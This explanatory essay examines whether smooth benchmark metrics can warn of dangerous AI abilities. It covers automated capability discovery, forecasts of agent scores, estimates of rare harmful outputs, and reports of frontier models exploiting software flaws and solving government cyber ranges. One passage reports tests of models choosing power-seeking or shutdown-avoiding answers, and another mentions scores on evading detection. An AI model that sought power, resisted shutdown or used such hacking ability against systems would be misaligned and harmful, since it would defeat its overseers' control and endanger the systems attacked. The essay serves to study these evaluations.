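| Predictor | Accuracy | Ratio of false alarms, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| Largest model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |

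Accuracy rose with model size, and the ratio of false alarms rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters up. Including race did not significantly change accuracy but increased the ratio considerably. A tester who had thought of the task but recorded only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

The largest model raised fewer false alarms than COMPAS for both groups, even when the prompt included race. For Black defendants, the false-alarm rate was 30 per cent for the model and 45 per cent for COMPAS. Another measure of fairness, which compares accuracy between the groups, showed no clear trend with model size, and no algorithm can be equal on every such measure. The researchers warn that data of this kind often contain errors and biases, which limits what can be concluded about real courts.

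The experiment shows that a public data set and 50 examples are enough to put a model to a use its developer never tested. It is weaker evidence that models have abilities nobody has thought to measure, because researchers had already asked people to make the same prediction from the same descriptions, and only the idea of asking a language model was new. The experiment also does not demonstrate a strong or sudden ability.

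### Loss on any text as a test

One reply to the argument is that forecasters don't need to write test questions, because they can compute loss on any text. A forecaster worried about an unusual skill could collect documents that record it, such as proofs or repair manuals, and measure how well a series of models predicts them. Loss is continuous, and scaling laws often fit it well on a fixed body of text. And because the training data covers an enormous range of human activity, nearly every skill that people have written down already contributes a little to the training loss.

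Measuring loss on documents about a subject removes the need for questions and answers and is easy once someone has named the subject, but someone still has to choose the documents. A single rare skill has too little effect on the loss over all text to be noticed, and even in a well-chosen document the important tokens can be few. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 1,000-token proof contain its decisive ideas. If the loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.1, the average over the document falls by 0.058 nats. A drop of 0.06 on each of the other 980 tokens, through better grammar and notation, would lower the average by almost the same amount.

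A measure based on loss can miss a change in a model's abilities, as in-context learning shows. Olsson and colleagues measured the benefit of context as a gap in loss, which can be computed on any text. That gap was similar across model sizes, although larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from examples in the prompt. A forecaster tracking the gap would have missed this improvement.

Researchers may also have no text with which to test for some abilities. If a model could find a kind of proof or software flaw that no person has found, there would be no document describing it on which to measure earlier models' loss.

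### Setting models to search for abilities

If people cannot think of every task, perhaps models can. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The two can also be the same model. The process repeats these steps:

1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a program with instructions and a scoring method.
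2. It tries the task on the subject, corrects errors and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. A program scores the answers or, if there is no single right answer, GPT-4o judges them.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents a task. Surprisingly, GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat".

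The search makes the list of abilities to test much longer with little effort, so it is a serious answer to the claim that important abilities will be missing from the list. It can also help with forecasting. If smaller models sometimes succeed at a newly invented task, a developer can extrapolate from their success rates to larger models, as with any other test.

Nobody knows how complete the list is. About 20 per cent of proposals were still new at the end of the 5,000 rounds, not far below the average of 27 per cent for the whole run. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract or interdisciplinary, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echolocation. Repeated runs with the same scientist gave similar collections, but this may only reflect what that model tends to propose, rather than complete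 coverage. Lu and colleagues recommend using several different models as scientists.

Checking the answers is also difficult. In a survey, people judged 92 per cent of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores mostly agreed with theirs (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). But the automatic judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, where a new ability is most likely to appear. The experiments also covered only single exchanges of text, not longer work with tools. Newer models should be better scientists and judges than those of 2024, but Lu and colleagues advise using the method to supplement other safety tests.

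Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) at the company Sakana AI extended the idea in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Their system keeps inventing tasks while it evolves a population of models by merging and altering existing ones. It makes tasks harder or easier according to how often the current models succeed, and it removes any task that none of them can solve. This suits their goal of producing models with varied skills, since an unsolved task may be broken. For a forecaster, the unsolved tasks are the most interesting, because the next model might be the first to solve them. Keeping the valid ones and retrying them on each new model would reveal a new ability soon after it appeared, but would not predict it before training.

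*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) proposes a statistical method for estimating how much knowledge a model has but does not show in its benchmark answers. For example, it can estimate how many theorems a model knows, including ones that don't appear in its answers. An evaluator still has to name a category of knowledge whose items can be counted. The method also doesn't identify the unseen items, so an estimate that a model knows 500 more theorems would not include which ones they are.

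### Whether general ability carries over

A forecaster may not need a complete list of abilities, because they tend to improve together, as Ruan and colleagues found on popular benchmarks. If an untested task depends on the same few components as those benchmarks, a forecast of general ability also applies to it. Results on the machine-invented tasks, which nobody had chosen as benchmarks, support this. When Lu and colleagues gave the tasks they had found with GPT-4o to Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, it did worse than GPT-4o in almost every group, though the gap was smaller in creative writing. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, because the model that invented the tasks had adjusted their difficulty to suit it.

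This is a good reason to expect a stronger model to do better on most untested tasks, but it isn't enough to predict how much better, or at what scale a model becomes good enough to matter. Predicting a task's score from general ability requires results from the task itself, to show where scores begin to rise. Even with such results, Owen's forecasts were much less accurate for individual tasks than for the average, and scores on some tasks fall as general ability improves.

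*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average success rate of 62.5 per cent. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, while two follow no simple pattern. A passenger who knows only the average cannot tell which trips are safe. Similarly, a developer who can forecast only general ability has reason to search broadly for new abilities once the model exists, but cannot tell which ones need safeguards before then.

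## Whether smooth metrics give warning of dangerous abilities

When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published the metric argument in 2023, many people in the technology industry feared that a larger model might suddenly gain a dangerous ability that nobody had predicted. More than 1,000 of them had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Stanford HAI's news report *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) gives Schaeffer's view that their paper perhaps allows people to stop worrying about this. If artificial general intelligence emerges, he said, "we should be able to see it coming".

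The paper made no forecasts, so its findings amount to a warning system only if several other things are also true:

1. Someone has named the danger before a model has the ability.
2. A test exists that gives credit for partial progress towards it.
3. Existing models score above noise on that test, so that there is a curve to extend.
4. Evaluators know which score corresponds to real harm.
5. Later training, better tools and bigger computing budgets do not lift the ability far above the measured score.

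The best-known dangers meet the first condition because they have already been identified. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed deception, cyber offence and weapons design as skills that a general-purpose model might acquire without its developer seeking them. If nobody has identified a danger, there is no test for it and therefore no curve of test results.

Evaluators also watch for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), which sets out the assumptions behind such tests, this works only if a model cannot gain the dangerous ability without the precursor, and if the gap in training computation between the two is wide enough for someone to notice. No good method exists for establishing in advance the order in which abilities will appear. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks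 can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways the warning can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or it may arrive with no precursor at all. The first failure can happen even when both abilities improve gradually.

### When only the whole task does harm

Many kinds of harm require a series of steps, and a break-in that stops halfway usually gains the intruder nothing. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model has the same probability p of completing each step once it has completed the earlier ones. The probability that it completes the whole attack is then p^20, which is the earlier p^L formula with steps in place of tokens.

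| Success per step | Success on all 20 steps | Attempts needed for a 90% chance of one success | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 199 | 3 steps |
| 0.85 | 3.9% | 59 | 4 steps |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 18 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 6 | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 2 | 69 steps |

If the success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the success rate for the whole attack rises from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent. A developer who measures the steps and finds rates of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 in three successive models can expect about 0.95 from the next and prepare for an attack that works about a third of the time. Another developer makes ten attempts with each model and records only whether the whole attack worked. That developer will most likely see no successes from the first two models and one from the third, and will be surprised when the fourth succeeds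 three or four times.

The third column matters because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time is already dangerous if failed attempts have no consequences, even though its score looks like noise. If a single failure alerts the defenders, the attacker needs a much more reliable model. The score at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on the target as well as the model.

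Measuring success on the steps of an attack gives warning only if evaluators report different kinds of step separately. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and a model completes 19 of them with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.05. The average is 0.943. If every step had that probability, the model would complete the whole attack 31 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 4 per cent. If the next model completes the weak step with probability 0.95, success on the whole attack rises to 78 per cent, while the average rises by less than five points. An average over steps can therefore hide an important change, as average loss can.

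A similar pattern appears in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the security company Irregular compared two OpenAI models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to the newer GPT-6 Astra, scores on tests of single skills changed only modestly. They rose from 94 to 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, and stayed at about 50 per cent on evading detection. Results on whole scenarios rose much more. Two of the three single-skill scores are now at their maximum, so they can't reflect further progress, which could still matter a great deal. If reliability rises from 0.99 to 0.999 per step, success on a 100-step task goes from 37 to 90 per cent, but a test of 100 single steps would typically show only a drop from one failure to none.

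### The missing vertical axis

The table also makes it unclear what "smooth" means, because the first column rises in small, nearly equal steps while the last rises very steeply, though both describe the same five models.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that no existing measure of ability is an interval scale, meaning one like degrees Celsius, on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a test is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who gets 4. Scores rank models more or less reliably, but the distance between two scores could correspond to a huge difference in ability or a trivial one. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a per cent, while for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative.

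The essay contrasts, for example, two popular graphs. Epoch AI's general index of model capability climbs in a roughly straight line, while METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards. The essay treats them as essentially the same graph with a stretched vertical axis.

This is a problem for both sides of the dispute about emergence. Changing the scale can make almost any rising curve look straight or steep, so neither a smooth curve under token edit distance nor a jump in exact match shows whether danger grows smoothly or suddenly. The essay's conclusion is pessimistic, but a warning does not require an interval scale. A thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can still warn of frost if someone has marked the freezing point. Scores that only rank models can likewise give warning if evaluators know the score at which harm begins and can forecast the next model's score. For an ability that has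 never yet done harm, nobody has been able to learn that score from experience.

### Forecasts for agents, checked against results

Some forecasters have tried to predict scores on tests that come closer to real work, where a model acts as an agent over many steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how well the best available models would do on three such tests. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix bugs in real software projects. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has research engineering tasks in machine learning.

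Their method needs only public information. It fits a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time, then an S-curve relating those ratings to test scores. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. To check the method, the researchers fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones on six standard tests. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates. Some of these predictions were for only two months ahead.

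The scaffold, the program that lets a model run commands and edit files, made a large difference to scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 per cent of the SWE-bench bugs with the team's simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for simple and well-developed scaffolds. The table gives the forecasts for well-developed scaffolds, with a 95 per cent interval for the date at which scores would reach 90 per cent.

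| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for 90% | Result reported in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | 93.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | 100% |

Anthropic published the results for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card. The software forecast was very good. The hacking forecast was about eight months too slow, or more if an earlier model had already passed 90 per cent, and the outcome fell at the edge of the interval. An S-curve through the two Cybench forecasts would have reached only about 75 per cent by early April. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges, and the model solved all 35. If it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5 per cent on the full set, but that is unlikely given its results on the rest.

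Pimpale and colleagues had expected errors in this direction. Nearly all their data came from models that improved mainly through pretraining, and they warned that reasoning models might progress faster. They also noted that few people had tried hard to get good scores on Cybench. Two outcomes are too few to establish how reliable the method is, though the pattern fits Owen's finding that individual tasks are harder to forecast than averages. On RE-Bench, the forecast interval for when models would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

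### Rare behaviour in a widely used model

A danger can also surface because more people use a model, even if the model hasn't changed. A developer might test a few thousand queries before release, while users may send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate from the small test how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be.

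The method replaces an all-or-nothing result with a continuous one. A single answer either contains dangerous information or does not, but every query has some probability of producing such an answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each test query and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they find that approximately

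−ln Q(n) = k × n^(−s)

where k and s are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 produces the dangerous answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then cuts −ln Q by a third. The forecast is about 1 in 470 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000, although the developer may never have seen the model give the dangerous answer.

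Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions concerning 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of success among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular text. In a smaller, more realistic check, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of these cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

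They also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the predicted probability of the worst choice was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on the questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. A developer would most need a forecast in those cases.

This is a clear example of a smooth metric giving warning of behaviour testers have not yet seen. The method works for a named behaviour in an existing model. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that users send the same kinds of query as the testers. An attacker who studies the model and changes tactics breaks that assumption. Small risks can also add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one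 succeeds is 63 per cent.

### How Claude Mythos learned to hack

Computer hacking is a good test of the argument that smooth metrics can give warning of dangerous abilities, because it meets the argument's conditions better than most dangers do. Researchers identified this danger early, a program can check whether an attack worked, and several organisations have tested long series of models for hacking ability.

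On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it to selected companies and software developers, so that they could repair important systems first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. It attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also make the model better at repairing flaws. This is the developer's own account, but it is plausible, because someone who understands a large program well enough to fix it has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

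Mythos Preview was much better than the previous model at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.6 on web browser flaws that the browser's makers had since repaired, and it produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was a description of Opus 4.6, not a forecast, but anyone who used it to predict the next model's abilities would have greatly underestimated them.

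Partial credit gave little warning of Mythos Preview's most severe results. Anthropic also grades the severity of the failures that its models can cause in about a thousand open-source projects, on a scale from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 once. These older models scored well above zero but about the same as each other, so their results showed no trend to extrapolate. Mythos Preview reached the first two levels 595 times, only about twice as often as each older model, but it reached level 5 ten times, which neither of them had done at all.

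Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to combine partial results into complete attacks. The 20-step example also depends on combining parts into a whole. Models could find flaws before they could reliably exploit them, so the precursor did come first, but it gave a warning of only about one model generation.

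How big the jump looks depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests, mostly about exploiting flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview near the end of 2026 instead of in April. Expressing the gap in months avoids having to interpret what one point on the index means, but the estimate still depends on the index having previously risen in a straight line.

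Epoch AI found weaker evidence of a sudden improvement in finding software flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined.

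### AISI's trend and its hardest test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The tasks would become 2.8 times as long in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9 times as long at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

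Even extrapolating at the faster rate would have given too little warning. AISI put the task length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Doubling every 4.7 months, that length would reach eight hours in 23 months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. The comparison is rough because AISI had timed experts on only some of these tasks and estimated the rest, and because Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily the most capable model at hacking when it was released. AISI also stresses that its curve describes past results and is not a prediction.

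The tests were becoming too easy. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can complete. On harder simulations it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve beyond that. A score from a small token budget can therefore be far below what a determined user would get.

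These simulations, called cyber ranges, are artificial company networks that a model has to break into or take over. A later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested was the first model to finish both of AISI's ranges, one of them in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI likewise found that an early version of the model performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while the April version performed much better. Evaluators who test an early version may therefore underestimate the abilities of the version that people will use.

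Both ranges were weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
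|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The success rate on the whole task rose from zero to 100 per cent between one tested model and the next. Time and cost are continuous measures and improved by a factor of about 2.5 between the two Astra models, but they can be measured only for models that succeed. A count of completed steps, like the one AISI keeps for one of its easier ranges, could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol had come close.

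It is unclear how far such a result applies to real companies. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test, but they would be on for ordinary users. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model got through Zero Energy every time, so the two testers evidently used different standards for a well-defended target. AISI notes that its trend data cannot show how well these abilities will work against defended systems in the real world, so it remains unclear how test scores relate to harm.

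### What people foresaw

The record is mixed, and it gets worse as the question becomes more specific.

| Date | What somebody expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *Model evaluation for extreme risks*: models may acquire hacking skills that nobody sought | Correct, with no date or level given |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI: a model may one day find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | OpenAI could no longer rule this out by August 2026 |
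| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues: 90% on Cybench in December 2026 | Reached by April 2026 |
| February 2026 | AISI: task length has been doubling every 4.7 months | The next leading models were well above this trend |
| 2026 | AISI: Zero Energy will last | Solved the first time AISI tested the Astra models on it |

People identified the danger about three years ahead, and a simple trend correctly predicted the year in which a model would score well on Cybench. Whenever a dated forecast was wrong, models had improved sooner than expected. A few cases from one field cannot show that forecasts are generally too slow, but a government that had planned its defences around these forecasts would have been late. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the latest results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title describes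 a sudden jump rather than smooth progress.

*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability long before any model approached it. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out that level, GPT-6 Astra was weeks from release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit access to the model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had done the same with Mythos Preview. Both companies based their restrictions directly on what the finished or nearly finished model could do. Defining the threshold in advance helped by establishing what to look for, and neither company needed to forecast when such abilities would appear.

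The abilities of leading closed models give some warning of what freely downloadable models may soon be able to do. AISI found that recent models with freely downloadable weights match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A defender who sees a new ability in a restricted model therefore has roughly that long before anyone can use it without the developer's safeguards. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

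### Manipulation

Hacking may be close to the best case for a warning based on graded scores. Manipulation is harder because a program can check whether an attack on a server worked, but not whether a person has been manipulated. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) names "human influence" among the areas that AISI tests, alongside cyber security and biology. AISI ran large-scale experiments to study how conversational models persuade people, and plotting a curve across models would require repeating such work for each model with comparable participants.

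The average change in people's opinions is a continuous measure and might well rise smoothly with scale. But it does not distinguish manipulation from good argument, since both can change opinions by the same amount. An experiment with short conversations would also miss the influence of a chatbot that someone talks to every day for a year. A developer could extend the curve to the next model and still not know the level at which harm begins.
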